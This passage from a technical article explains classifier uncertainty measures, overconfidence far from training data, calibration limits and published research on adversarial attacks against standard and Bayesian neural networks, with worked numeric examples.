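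| Input and label | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear digit, "7" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Brown panda, "panda" | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| X-ray of a healthy patient with misleading marks, "ill" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The digit and the panda have the same average confidence and total entropy, and only mutual information distinguishes them. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) notes that mutual information equals the average divergence of the networks' predictions from their mean. For the panda, this divergence is 0.48 bits for network 1 and 0.36 bits for network 2, so the mutual information is 0.42 bits.

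The mutual information for the X-ray is zero because all the networks share the same misleading cue, which neither this measure nor averaging can reveal. Johnson and colleagues found the same problem in a small experiment, where an ensemble with plenty of training data converged on confident but incorrect probabilities because its networks could not represent the true pattern. High mutual information is also hard to interpret, because networks may disagree about a job application for much the same reason that they disagree about a brown panda.

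Johnson and colleagues propose collecting two independent labels for each training input and training a model to predict the second label after seeing the first. If a coin is known to be fair, one flip that lands heads does not change the forecast for the next. If the coin is equally likely to have a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of heads, the forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.82. The original forecast times the rise is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, which equals the variance of the coin's true probability around 0.5. This variance is the grouping loss in the example of the day and night photographs. Johnson and colleagues prove that the method works for any model calibrated on pairs of labels. But this calibration is still relative to a distribution of inputs, so the proof guarantees nothing about inputs from outside that distribution.

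### Confidence far from the data

Many networks consist of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that the possible inputs divide into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a fixed weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what happens when somebody multiplies an input x by a growing number α. Beyond some value of α, the scaled input αx stays in one region for good. The score for label k there is

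zₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where the weights vₖ and the constant aₖ no longer change. The gap between the highest score and any other grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing gap into a confidence that approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every x, provided that no two labels have identical weights in any region.

Suppose a classifier sorts fruit into "unripe" and "ripe" by x, the number of days since picking, and its training examples cover days 1 to 7. It has two ReLUs, and the score for "ripe" exceeds the score for "unripe" by

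g(x) = −3 + 1.5 × max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 5)

With two labels, the probability of "ripe" is 1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

| Days since picking | Score gap g | Probability of "ripe" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 13 | 0.999998 |

After day 5, the gap grows by 0.5 a day for ever. By day 25 the fruit has rotted and neither label is right, but the classifier is almost certain that it is ripe. (Before day 1 both units return zero, so the gap stays at −3 and the confidence at 0.95. The theorem's condition on the weights excludes regions like this one.)

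Temperature scaling does not help, because it only divides the gap by a fixed number. With the temperature of 2.16 from the earlier example, confidence reaches 0.999998 on day 55 instead of day 25.

Averaging several networks does not reliably help either. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves that, under mild conditions, an ensemble's uncertainty settles at a fixed value as one input feature grows without limit, whether uncertainty is measured by confidence or by mutual information. Suppose that four of five networks become certain that old fruit is ripe and the fifth becomes certain that it is unripe. The average probability of "ripe" then stays at 0.8 and the mutual information at 0.72 bits, both on day 100 and on day 10,000. If all five networks agree, the confidence approaches 1 and the mutual information approaches 0. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024)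 adds that small changes to the input have less and less effect on the probabilities as the feature grows, so looking at nearby inputs would not reveal the problem.

The theorem probably matters less for photographs than for measurements. Pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far a photograph can be scaled up. But if a nurse enters a blood value in micrograms instead of milligrams, the number is a thousand times too large.

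The theorem also does not cover some network designs. *Layer normalisation* rescales the values inside a layer to a standard average and spread, so their size no longer depends on the size of the input. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) notes that the scores then stay bounded, so the confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks that predict a number, a single such layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded on every input. Without one, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. In the paper's experiments, the outputs of networks of ordinary width with such a layer also levelled off outside the training range.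 Bounded scores can still produce high confidence, since with two labels a gap of only 10 between the scores gives a confidence of 0.99995.

### Training for low confidence away from the data

Hein and colleagues also proposed a remedy that resembles training against adversarial inputs. It searches around a noise image for the point where the network is most confident, and trains the network to assign equal probability to every class there. *Outlier exposure*, a simpler method, trains the network to do the same on a large collection of unrelated images, without searching around them. Neither method guarantees low confidence far from the training data.

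Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, gave the first method that does. They estimate how common inputs like x are among the classifier's own training inputs, p_in(x), and among unrelated images, p_out(x). If pₖ(x) is the network's usual probability for label k, the corrected probability is

w(x) × pₖ(x) + (1 − w(x)) / K, where w(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

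Both estimates are sums of bell curves, and the curves for unrelated images are wider. Far from the data, p_in is therefore negligible compared with p_out, and every label's probability approaches 1/K. In the fruit example, if each estimate is a single bell curve centred on day 4, with a standard deviation of 2 days for p_in and 20 for p_out, the confidence is 0.91 on day 5 and 0.50 on day 25. The method reduced accuracy slightly in Meinke and Hein's tests, raising the error rate from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100.

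Rashid and colleagues instead add an extra label for out-of-scope inputs. The ordinary scores are weighted sums of the values in the network's last hidden layer, and the extra label's score is a weighted sum of the squares of those values, with positive weights. Squares grow faster than the values themselves, so the extra label has the highest score on inputs far from the data. If the fruit classifier's score for "unripe" is 0 and the extra label's score is 0.02 times the sum of the two squared values, minus 3, the extra label gets a probability of 0.003 on day 5 and 0.97 on day 25.

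Rashid and colleagues tested this on noise images scaled up 10,000 times, with a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images. Standard networks accepted at least 99.4% of the scaled noise, while networks with the extra label accepted none. The method did less well on a more realistic mixture of noise and images from other datasets. A standard network trained on CIFAR-100 accepted 77% of this mixture, and one with the extra label accepted 26%. A network with a plain "none" label, which has no guarantee far from the data, accepted 28%. Most of the improvement on realistic images therefore seems to come from training on unrelated images, which both methods do, rather than from the squared scores.

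### Confidently classified nonsense

The best-known images of this kind come from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). For each label, their program kept the image that a network had so far given the highest confidence for that label. It repeatedly picked one of these images, altered it at random, and ran the network on the result. If the network gave the new image higher confidence for any label than the image kept for that label, the new image replaced the old one.

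With a LeNet trained on handwritten digits, the median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations, although the images looked nothing like digits. AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, was more resistant. When the program altered pixels separately, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 labels reached 99%. When the program evolved formulas that draw regular patterns, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Many of these patterns contained a feature of the named object, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that, to get a high confidence, an image needs only the features that distinguish a label from the others, not all the features of a typical member of the class.

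They also retrained LeNet with an eleventh label for the nonsense images. The retrained network recognised the old images, but the program kept finding new ones that fooled it through many rounds of retraining.

These experiments do not measure errors on legitimate inputs. Static is out of scope, so a digit classifier could read every legible digit correctly and still call static a 7 with confidence 0.9999. The one-sided demand covers only unambiguous legitimate inputs, so this answer does not violate it. An operator may still care, because software that receives images of unknown origin will act on such an answer. If "none of these" were among the labels, calling static a 7 would be an ordinary confident error.

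### When the right option is missing

Decision models receive out-of-scope inputs whenever the developer's list of options is incomplete. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 54 support tickets whose correct queue they had removed from the options. One version of the test included "none of the above" as the right answer, while in the other every option was wrong. They tested Jev, two versions of Laya, and three sizes of Kev, a family of small open models.

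| Model | Chose "none of the above" when offered | Average confidence without that option | Average confidence on ordinary tickets | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 56% | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Laya, English version | 100% | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 76% | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Kev, 0.8 billion parameters | 96% | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Kev, 4 billion | 93% | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
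| Kev, 9 billion | 98% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Separation is the chance that a random ordinary ticket gets higher confidence than a random out-of-scope one when the classifier can't answer "none of the above". Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5.

Jev did worst. Without "none of the above", its confidence averaged 0.89 on tickets where it could not be right. An average that high means at least 45% of the tickets had confidence above 0.8, so software that skips review above that threshold would have sent them to a wrong queue. On the main ticket and phishing questions in the same benchmark, Jev was the best, or tied for best, at giving its errors lower confidence than its correct answers, so an operator who had checked only ordinary tickets would have had no warning of the problem.

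The 56% figure is based on 54 tickets, so its margin of error is about 13 points, which is too small to explain the difference from Kev. A model that chose "none of the above" too readily would also score well on this test, so an operator should also measure how often a model chooses it on ordinary tickets.

The models differed in a similar way on the ambiguous tickets, which didn't include the customer's tier. Jev gave one of two equally good priorities an average confidence of 0.89, while the three Kev models gave their top choice between 0.28 and 0.51.

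Earlier work that Sharma and colleagues cite also suggests that an explicit option for out-of-scope requests matters. Zaera and colleagues (2025) found that how well dialogue systems detect such requests depends on whether they have a label for them. Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) compared general language models with a smaller model trained for the task, and the language models did better only at detecting out-of-scope requests.

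### What these failures share with adversarial errors

In both kinds of failure, the classifier is confident without evidence for its answer. The fruit classifier's score gap grows because x is larger, although being 25 days old is no evidence that a fruit is ripe. The perturbed panda picture gets a high score for "gibbon", although the animal looks no more like a gibbon than it did before the perturbation.

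The classifier should abstain on rotten fruit, but it should still answer "panda" for the perturbed photograph. Lowering confidence with distance from the training data would do little to prevent a confident answer of "gibbon", at least if distance is measured by pixel values, because the perturbed photograph is extremely close to an ordinary one.

Unusual inputs such as rotten fruit or misdirected job applications reach a classifier by accident, so an operator can estimate from a sample how often they get confident answers. An attacker instead searches for the worst case. Meinke and Hein measured the effect of such a search on noise images, using networks trained on five datasets. Without the search, a standard network gave a random test image higher confidence than a random noise image 93% to 97% of the time. When they searched a region around each of 200 noise images for the point with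 the highest confidence, the test image got higher confidence only 0% to 1.4% of the time.

In all of these searches, the standard network's confidence exceeded its median confidence on real test images. The same happened with ensembles of five networks and with outlier exposure. The search succeeded at most 3.5% of the time against networks trained with Hein and colleagues' remedy. It never succeeded against Meinke and Hein's own method, which guarantees that confidence within those regions stays below 11% when there are ten labels.

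## Does calibration on legitimate inputs rule out confident adversarial errors?

One might expect calibration to prevent confident adversarial errors, by the following argument:

1. Many adversarial inputs, such as the perturbed panda, are legitimate.
2. A classifier that is calibrated on legitimate inputs is rarely wrong when its confidence is high.
3. So an attacker can rarely get a confident error out of such a classifier.

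The argument fails because calibration concerns inputs drawn from a distribution, whereas the conclusion concerns inputs that an attacker picks. It would hold if the classifier were calibrated at every input, but that requires the classifier to be right on every unambiguous input, so the argument would assume its conclusion. Weaker kinds of calibration, which developers can achieve, still limit some attackers, and the limits are easy to calculate.

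### Attackers who send one kind of input

If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on average, the fraction of wrong answers among those with confidence τ or higher is at most 1 − τ. Confident errors therefore make up at most 1 − τ of all inputs, or 1% when τ is 0.99.

Suppose an attacker sends random inputs from a set A, such as photographs taken in fog, which makes up a fraction β of ordinary inputs. Average calibration allows every confident error to fall in A, so the best available limit is

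P(confident error | A) ≤ (1 − τ) / β

When β is 1 − τ or less, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the limit says nothing.

Calibration within A gives a better limit. Take the classifier's confident answers in A, add up the amounts by which confidence exceeds correctness (1 or 0), and divide by the number of all inputs, inside A and outside. Suppose the result is at most a tolerance α. Confident errors in A then make up at most (1 − τ)β + α of all inputs, and dividing by β gives

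P(confident error | A) ≤ (1 − τ) + α/β

Ye and Li derive the same α/β term for new mixes of inputs. The two limits below are for τ = 0.99 and α = 0.001.

| Share of ordinary inputs in the set (β) | Limit from average calibration | Limit from calibration within the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | none | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | none | none |

So if 1% of ordinary photographs are foggy, a tolerance of one in a thousand still permits confident errors on 11% of them.

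Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure the tolerance relative to each group instead of all inputs, so the limit for groups in their collection does not depend on β. However, smaller groups require more data. The simplest version of their analysis requires about log|C| / (α⁶γ⁶) labelled examples, where |C| is the number of groups and γ is the smallest share of inputs that a group may have. Halving γ multiplies this number by 64, although they also give a method that needs fewer examples.

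These limits assume that the attacker sends random members of the set. An attacker who can query the classifier in advance, and who knows the right answers, can discard the inputs that the classifier gets right. If 11% of foggy photographs lead to confident errors, an attacker who tries 40 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one. Even if the rate is 1%, 300 tries give a 95% chance.

### Confident errors close to almost every noisy image

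An attacker can find errors much more easily by choosing the direction of a small change to an input than by trying changes at random. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) calculated how close the nearest error must be when a classifier makes occasional mistakes on noisy images.

Suppose somebody adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n values in an image. Suppose also that the boundary between right and wrong answers near this image is flat and lies at a distance d, measured as the length of a straight line in the n-dimensional space of images. Only the part of the noise that points directly at the boundary matters, and this part is Gaussian with standard deviation σ however large n is. The classifier errs when it exceeds d. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard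 Gaussian, the error rate is μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1% and σ = 0.1, d is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The noise has a typical length of σ√n. In three dimensions this is 0.17, less than d. In a small colour photograph with 3,072 values it is 5.54, about 24 times d. So a classifier that errs on only 1% of random changes of typical length 5.54 also errs on a well-chosen change of length 0.23. Spread evenly over the photograph, that change moves each value by 0.004, roughly one step in an 8-bit file.

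The boundaries of neural networks are not flat, but a theorem called the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* applies to boundaries of any shape. Among all sets of errors that have probability μ under the noise, a set with a flat boundary is the farthest from the noisy images. So for any classifier, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

Calibration on legitimate inputs does not rule out confident adversarial errors. Suppose a classifier has confidence 0.99 on every noisy copy of a photograph and is right on 99% of them. It is perfectly calibrated on these images, but at a confidence threshold of τ = 0.99 all its errors are confident, and half of the noisy copies are within a distance of 0.23 from a confident error. A classifier whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones would have fewer confident errors, but the distance to the nearest one grows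 very slowly as they become rarer.

| Share of noisy images with a confident error | Half of the noisy images are at most this far from one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 |

Making confident errors ten thousand times rarer thus doubles the distance at best.

The inequality applies to the noisy copies but not to the original photograph, and nobody knows the distribution of ordinary photographs well enough to prove a similar result for them. Ford and colleagues therefore measured the distance from original images to the nearest error they could find. On two image datasets, this distance was usually close to the flat-boundary prediction. For example, when they added noise with σ = 0.08 to an image of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246 from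 the original, and they found one at 0.189, whereas the noise had a typical length of 31.4. When they searched for any wrong label, they found an error at 0.024, where the network classified the image as an indri, a kind of lemur. They did not report the network's confidence in these errors.

The inequality would not constrain a classifier that never erred under noise, but training on noisy images does not produce one. When Ford and colleagues trained with noise of σ = 0.15, accuracy reached 99.9% on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

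### Robust but miscalibrated, calibrated but fragile

Calibration and robustness are logically independent. For example, suppose half the messages the shop receives are about refunds, and a program answers "refund" with confidence 0.99 to all of them, whatever they say. An attacker cannot change its answer or its confidence, so its robust accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy of 50%. Half its answers are confident errors, and its expected calibration error is 0.49. A classifier could also be right on every message under every allowed change but always report a confidence of 0.6, which would give it a calibration error of 0.4.

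A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on legitimate inputs and still make confident errors on adversarial ones. Suppose it has to tell pandas from gibbons, and the photographs of each animal come from a different camera. One camera always records an even number for the last pixel value, and the other always records an odd one. A classifier that looks only at this value is right on every photograph from this distribution, with confidence 1, so it is perfectly calibrated there. An attacker who changes the value by one makes the classifier wrong on every photograph, still with confidence 1.

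This classifier is also multicalibrated for every group of the original photographs, because it makes no mistakes on them. Adding more groups or reducing the tolerance to zero would not expose the problem. The altered photographs are legitimate, since they still plainly show pandas and gibbons, but they have probability zero under the distribution on which the classifier is calibrated.

Real classifiers rarely depend on a single pixel value, but the X-ray classifier that used technicians' marks had the same fault. An attacker could add those marks to an image.

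### When multicalibration carries over to an attacker's inputs

Multicalibration does protect against some new distributions, as the discussion of foggy roads and refund policies showed. The guarantee comes from *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022), which studies how to use patient records from one hospital to estimate averages at others and is not concerned with attackers. The usual method estimates the odds that a record for each kind of patient comes from the new hospital rather than the old one, then reweights the old records by those odds. Both steps must be repeated for each new hospital.

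Kim and colleagues instead train one predictor on the old records and make it multicalibrated for a whole class of possible weightings. They prove that at any new hospital its error is at most slightly larger than that of the best reweighting in the class. *HappyMap* (2023) explains that the estimate is accurate if the true odds are in the class. Otherwise, the predictor is only guaranteed to do about as well as the best weighting in the class, which may be a poor one.

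Kim and colleagues' main theorem uses a weak version of multicalibration called *multiaccuracy*, which requires only that errors average out within each weighted group. This is enough to estimate a hospital's average but not to judge individual answers. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) states that calibration itself carries over when the predictor is multicalibrated at each level of its predictions and the class contains the *density ratio* (how many times more common each input has become).

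The guarantee also depends on the two conditions described earlier, that each input keeps its right answer and that every input possible in the new distribution was also possible in the old one. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) includes both conditions in its theorem on reweighting.

Some attackers satisfy these conditions. Suppose night photographs are a listed group and make up half of the ordinary inputs. An attacker who sends only night photographs has a density ratio of 2 at night and 0 by day. With the tolerance used above, confident errors can then affect at most 1.2% of the photographs. But most of the attackers operators worry about break at least one condition.

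A small perturbation usually doesn't change the right answer, so the perturbed panda satisfies the condition on labels. It fails the condition on possible inputs if perturbed photographs never occurred in ordinary use, as with the last pixel value. A developer can give perturbed photographs a positive probability by adding them to the training data. The guarantee then covers perturbations in the proportions the developer used, or in other proportions whose density ratio is in the class.

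Calibration is harder to guarantee on inputs chosen by an attacker who adapts to the classifier. Suppose the attacker has a copy of the finished classifier and sends only inputs that it misclassifies with confidence at least τ. The classifier's accuracy on this set is 0, so it cannot be calibrated there. Every input the attacker sends succeeds, even if such inputs are rare. If the set happens to be in the collection, multicalibration limits its share of ordinary inputs to at most α/τ, or about one in a thousand with the numbers above. If it isn't, the only limit is the 1% from average calibration.

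The developer cannot list this set in advance, because it depends on the classifier that training will produce. Program size also matters. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that if a circuit of size s can recognise each group in the collection, some multicalibrated predictor has size roughly s / (α⁴γ) or less. The predictor can therefore be far larger than the circuits that define the groups, and an attacker who runs a copy of it to choose inputs is then using a more complex rule than any in the collection. The attacker can also recognise a panda by eye, which perhaps no program in the collection can do.

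Attackers can also change how likely a label is to be correct for a given input. Suppose that in ordinary traffic, nine in ten customers who write "your manager promised me a refund on the phone" are telling the truth. A classifier without access to the phone records is calibrated on these messages if it gives "refund" a probability of 0.9. If fraudsters learn the sentence and add 1,000 false copies to 1,000 ordinary ones, only 900 of the 2,000 messages are truthful, and the right probability falls to 0.45. Reweighting old messages by their text can't correct the probability, because the text is the same in both groups.

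Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to changes of this kind by letting the groups depend on the right answer as well as on the input, so that one group could be false claims about managers. They prove that if the collection of groups covers all the relevant density ratios, no rule for adjusting the predictions can improve them much in any of the new distributions. But a multicalibrated predictor may no longer exist. If the collection includes a group that weights each input by its outcome, the prediction has to equal the outcome itself, which is impossible when the outcome is partly random. The refund messages have the same problem, because no single probability is right both before and after the fraudsters arrive.

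### Conditions under which no adversarial examples exist

Confident adversarial errors would be impossible if a classifier were right near every valid input and unsure everywhere else. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into a theorem about *Bayesian neural networks*. A Bayesian network gives every possible set of parameters a probability, based on prior assumptions and how well the set fits the training labels. It then averages the predictions of all the sets. In effect it is a very large ensemble, so the mutual information, which measures how much the members disagree, can serve as its epistemic uncertainty.

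By an adversarial example, Gal and Smith mean either an input far from the training data that gets a confident answer, or a small change to a confidently classified input that leads to a different confident answer. For a classifier with two labels, their conditions are:

- No training input carries both labels.
- The probability of each label changes continuously with the input, without jumps.
- Every network in the average gives the right label of every training input a probability of 1.
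- The classifier gives the same output for an input and for every transformed version of it that has the same right answer, such as a shifted picture. For the purposes of the proof, all these transformed versions count as training inputs.
- Away from the training inputs, the networks disagree so much that the mutual information exceeds the entropy of a prediction made with probability τ. For τ = 0.9, this entropy is 0.47 bits.

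The proof starts from any training input labelled "panda", where the probability of "panda" is 1. Because this probability changes continuously, it stays above 0.9 within some small ball around the input. Outside all such balls, the mutual information is above 0.47 bits. The entropy of the average prediction is at least as large as the mutual information, so it is also above 0.47 bits, and both labels therefore have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. Every possible input thus either lies in a ball and gets the label of a nearby training input, or has a confidence below 0.9.

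The balls can be tiny, so a classifier might satisfy the theorem by recognising only its training inputs and abstaining on everything else. The condition on transformations is meant to prevent this. Gal and Smith illustrate the condition with a dataset that Gilmer, Metz and colleagues built to study adversarial examples. It consists of two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to say which sphere a point is on. An ordinary network trained on 50 million random points still made mistakes that an attacker could find by moving along a sphere.

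Rotating a point around the centre never changes its correct class. If a developer builds this into the network by making its output depend only on the distance from the centre, one training point from each sphere is enough to classify every point on both. Gal and Smith compare four idealised classifiers on this dataset.

| Classifier | Can it be wrong on a sphere with high confidence? | Can it be confident far from both spheres? | Which points on the spheres does it answer? |
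|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Yes | Yes | Most |
| Ordinary network with rotation built in | No | Yes | All |
| Bayesian network | No | No | Only those near training points |
| Bayesian network with rotation built in | No | No | All |

Building rotation into the networks removes the errors on the spheres. Disagreement among the networks removes the confident answers elsewhere, such as at a point a distance of 5 from the centre. The researchers think an extra label for "neither sphere" would not be a simple substitute, because infinitely many distances would need that label and a finite training set contains only some of them.

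### How much the conditions assume

Gal and Smith themselves question several of these conditions. They point out that the ban on ambiguous training inputs excludes digits that could be a 1 or a 7. They expect a similar proof to allow such inputs if the classifier abstained when mutual information is high instead of when confidence is low. The classifier could then still answer on an ambiguous digit, because the mutual information there can be zero.

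The transformations are a bigger problem, because nobody can list all the changes to a photograph that preserve the right answer. If a developer leaves out a valid one, the classifier abstains on inputs it should recognise. Including an invalid one is worse, because the classifier can then no longer distinguish some inputs that have different right answers. For example, a digit classifier that ignores rotation has to give the same answer for a 6 and a 9.

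The theorem also gets much of its strength from combining this condition with the one about training inputs. Read literally, the definition of the transformations includes any rule that turns one panda picture into another. A classifier that gives the right label a probability of 1 on all transformed versions is then right on every unambiguous legitimate input, as long as the training set contains each label. For those inputs, the theorem assumes the correctness that an operator would like to prove. It adds the conclusion that the classifier also has low confidence on inputs that are not legitimate.

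If the developer builds in only a few transformations, the balls may contain legitimate inputs with a different label. Suppose a fruit classifier is trained only on examples from day 1 ("unripe") and day 7 ("ripe"). Fruit ripens on day 3, but the classifier gives "unripe" a probability above 0.9 until day 3.5, so it confidently mislabels fruit from day 3.2. This can happen even if the classifier fits both training examples perfectly and has low confidence everywhere outside the two balls.

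The condition on mutual information also needs a small correction, because no continuous classifier can satisfy it. At the outer edge of the region that the balls cover, continuity keeps the probability of one label at 0.9 or more, so the entropy, and therefore the mutual information, is at most 0.47 bits. But the edge lies outside the balls, where the condition requires mutual information above 0.47 bits. The rest of the proof still works if the condition instead requires confidence of at most 0.9 outside the balls. The corrected theorem applies to any kind of classifier, which is consistent with Gal and Smith's remark that the argument extends to other models, such as one that compares an input with its nearest training example and abstains if the distance is too large.

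Gal and Smith stress that they did not prove that a network meeting their conditions exists. They treat this as a question for experiments.

### Experiments with nearly ideal networks

Gal and Smith approximated the ideal with *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which samples networks from almost exactly the right probability distribution but is slow and practical only for small networks. They trained on artificial images of the digits 0, 1 and 4 from a generator they had built, so they could calculate how probable any image was. The mutual information was high where the images were improbable, as the theorem requires.

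They then attacked this network and an ordinary one with a method that had won a 2017 competition for adversarial attacks. For comparison, they also added random noise of the same size.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Network | Labels changed by the attack | Labels changed by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Bayesian | 14% | 10% |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | Bayesian | 32% | 23% |
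| 0.2 | Ordinary | 97% | 3% |

The attack was hardly more effective than noise against the Bayesian network, and the entropy of the network's predictions rose on the attacked images. But the attack may have been too weak. At each step, it used only one newly sampled network to compute the direction in which to change the image, whereas the classifier averages the predictions of many sampled networks.

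For larger networks, developers need a faster approximation. A common one is *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a single network and treats each resulting version as a sample. Gal and Smith found that dropout leaves "holes", regions far from the training data where the sampled networks give nearly the same predictions and the mutual information is close to zero. Their attack searches for these holes by compressing images to points on a two-dimensional map and measuring the classifier's uncertainty across a grid on that map. It then picks the confident grid points farthest from any training image and converts them into images.

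In a test with only 15 images, 76% of these nonsense pictures got a confidence above 0.9. A standard attack that follows the network's gradients succeeded 60% of the time. The new attack needs only the network's outputs, not its parameters. Averaging several dropout networks closed some of the holes. It also lowered the success rate of the competition-winning attack on ordinary digits, from 37% to 26% at a radius of 0.1 and from 91% to 79% at 0.175. Gal and Smith concluded from these results that the main obstacle was the approximation, and that better methods of sampling networks were needed.

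### Later attacks on Bayesian networks

Other researchers later reported that Bayesian neural networks resist attacks even without special training. For example, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* that the Bayesian networks were much more robust than an ordinary one. But the attacks in that study targeted an ordinary network, and an attack aimed at the Bayesian networks would be a harder test.

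Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, ran such tests and also checked the code behind several earlier claims. They found errors that had weakened the attacks. Some programs applied softmax twice, and in others numbers overflowed, so the gradients that should have guided the attack came out as zero. One earlier study had reported 97% accuracy under attack for a network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but this fell to 2.2% after the corrections. Feng and colleagues reject only that study's experiments and accept its theory, which concerns the limit of infinite training data. They also corrected the code for another paper, Smith and Gal's *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, and found that the network's uncertainty was then no better than chance at picking out adversarial images.

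In their experiments, Feng and colleagues based each attack step on the average prediction of ten sampled networks. The attack radius was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. A stronger version of the attack first searched for a misclassification, then reduced the network's uncertainty about it. To test whether uncertainty could reveal attacks, the researchers mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. A perfect detector would score about 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first 12.5%.

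| Network | MNIST accuracy, clean | MNIST accuracy, attacked | MNIST warning score | FashionMNIST accuracy, attacked | FashionMNIST warning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% | 0.6% | 60% | 6.7% | 41% |
| Dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 27% | 5.4% | 29% |
| Function-space variational inference, a recent approximation | 99.3% | 0.6% | 18% | 5.5% | 24% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | not tested | 8.0% | not tested |

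The Bayesian networks were no more accurate under attack than the ordinary one, and Feng and colleagues found no significant difference at smaller radii either. With the two approximate methods, uncertainty was misleading as a warning, because it was lower on attacked images than on clean ones. Uncertainty from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was a better warning. It distinguished attacked images from clean ones better than chance on MNIST, but worse than chance on FashionMNIST.

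The same networks had very useful uncertainty on clean images. When Feng and colleagues repeated the rejection test on clean MNIST images alone, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo averaged 99.98% accuracy. These networks are a realistic counterpart of the classifier that reads only the last pixel value, because they have good uncertainty on ordinary inputs but fail almost completely on slightly altered ones.

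None of this contradicts the theorem, because the networks that Feng and colleagues attacked do not have all the relevant transformations built in, and nobody has shown that their uncertainty rises fast enough outside the balls. But the results undermine the hope that better sampling would bring real networks close to the ideal, since Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the best sampling method available, failed too. It more likely failed because the sampled networks share weaknesses that even an exact average cannot remove.

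Attacks can also target uncertainty directly. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) trained a small Bayesian network on handwritten digits and tested it on digits and on pictures of letters, which are out of scope. Without an attack, the network was much more uncertain about the letters. Arce and colleagues then made small changes to the digits to raise the network's uncertainty, and to the letters to lower it. Lowering uncertainty took larger changes than raising it, but at a distance of 0.5 the difference in uncertainty between digits and letters had nearly disappeared.

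Raising the classifier's uncertainty on legitimate digits makes it abstain, which takes up an operator's time but causes no confident errors. Lowering its uncertainty on letters makes the software act on a meaningless answer. This was harder to do than raising it on digits, which gives some support to the idea that disagreement grows away from the training data. Arce and colleagues saw the same tendency in a simple statistical model with ten data points, where most changes that raised uncertainty moved the input away from the data.

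More recent work supplements Bayesian averaging instead of relying on it alone for robustness. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) adds a probabilistic model of the attacker to the training of Bayesian networks. One version trains the network on both ordinary inputs and inputs altered by several kinds of attack at different strengths. The tests include the two-stage attack that Feng and colleagues developed.

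## Whether easily attacked inputs are the miscalibrated ones

Neither calibration nor robustness implies the other, but the two may be related in the networks that developers train. An input is easy to attack if a very small change to it alters the classifier's answer. If classifiers are overconfident mainly on such inputs, an operator could find the overconfidence by testing which inputs are easy to attack. Training that makes inputs harder to attack might then improve calibration too.

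### Ten groups of test images

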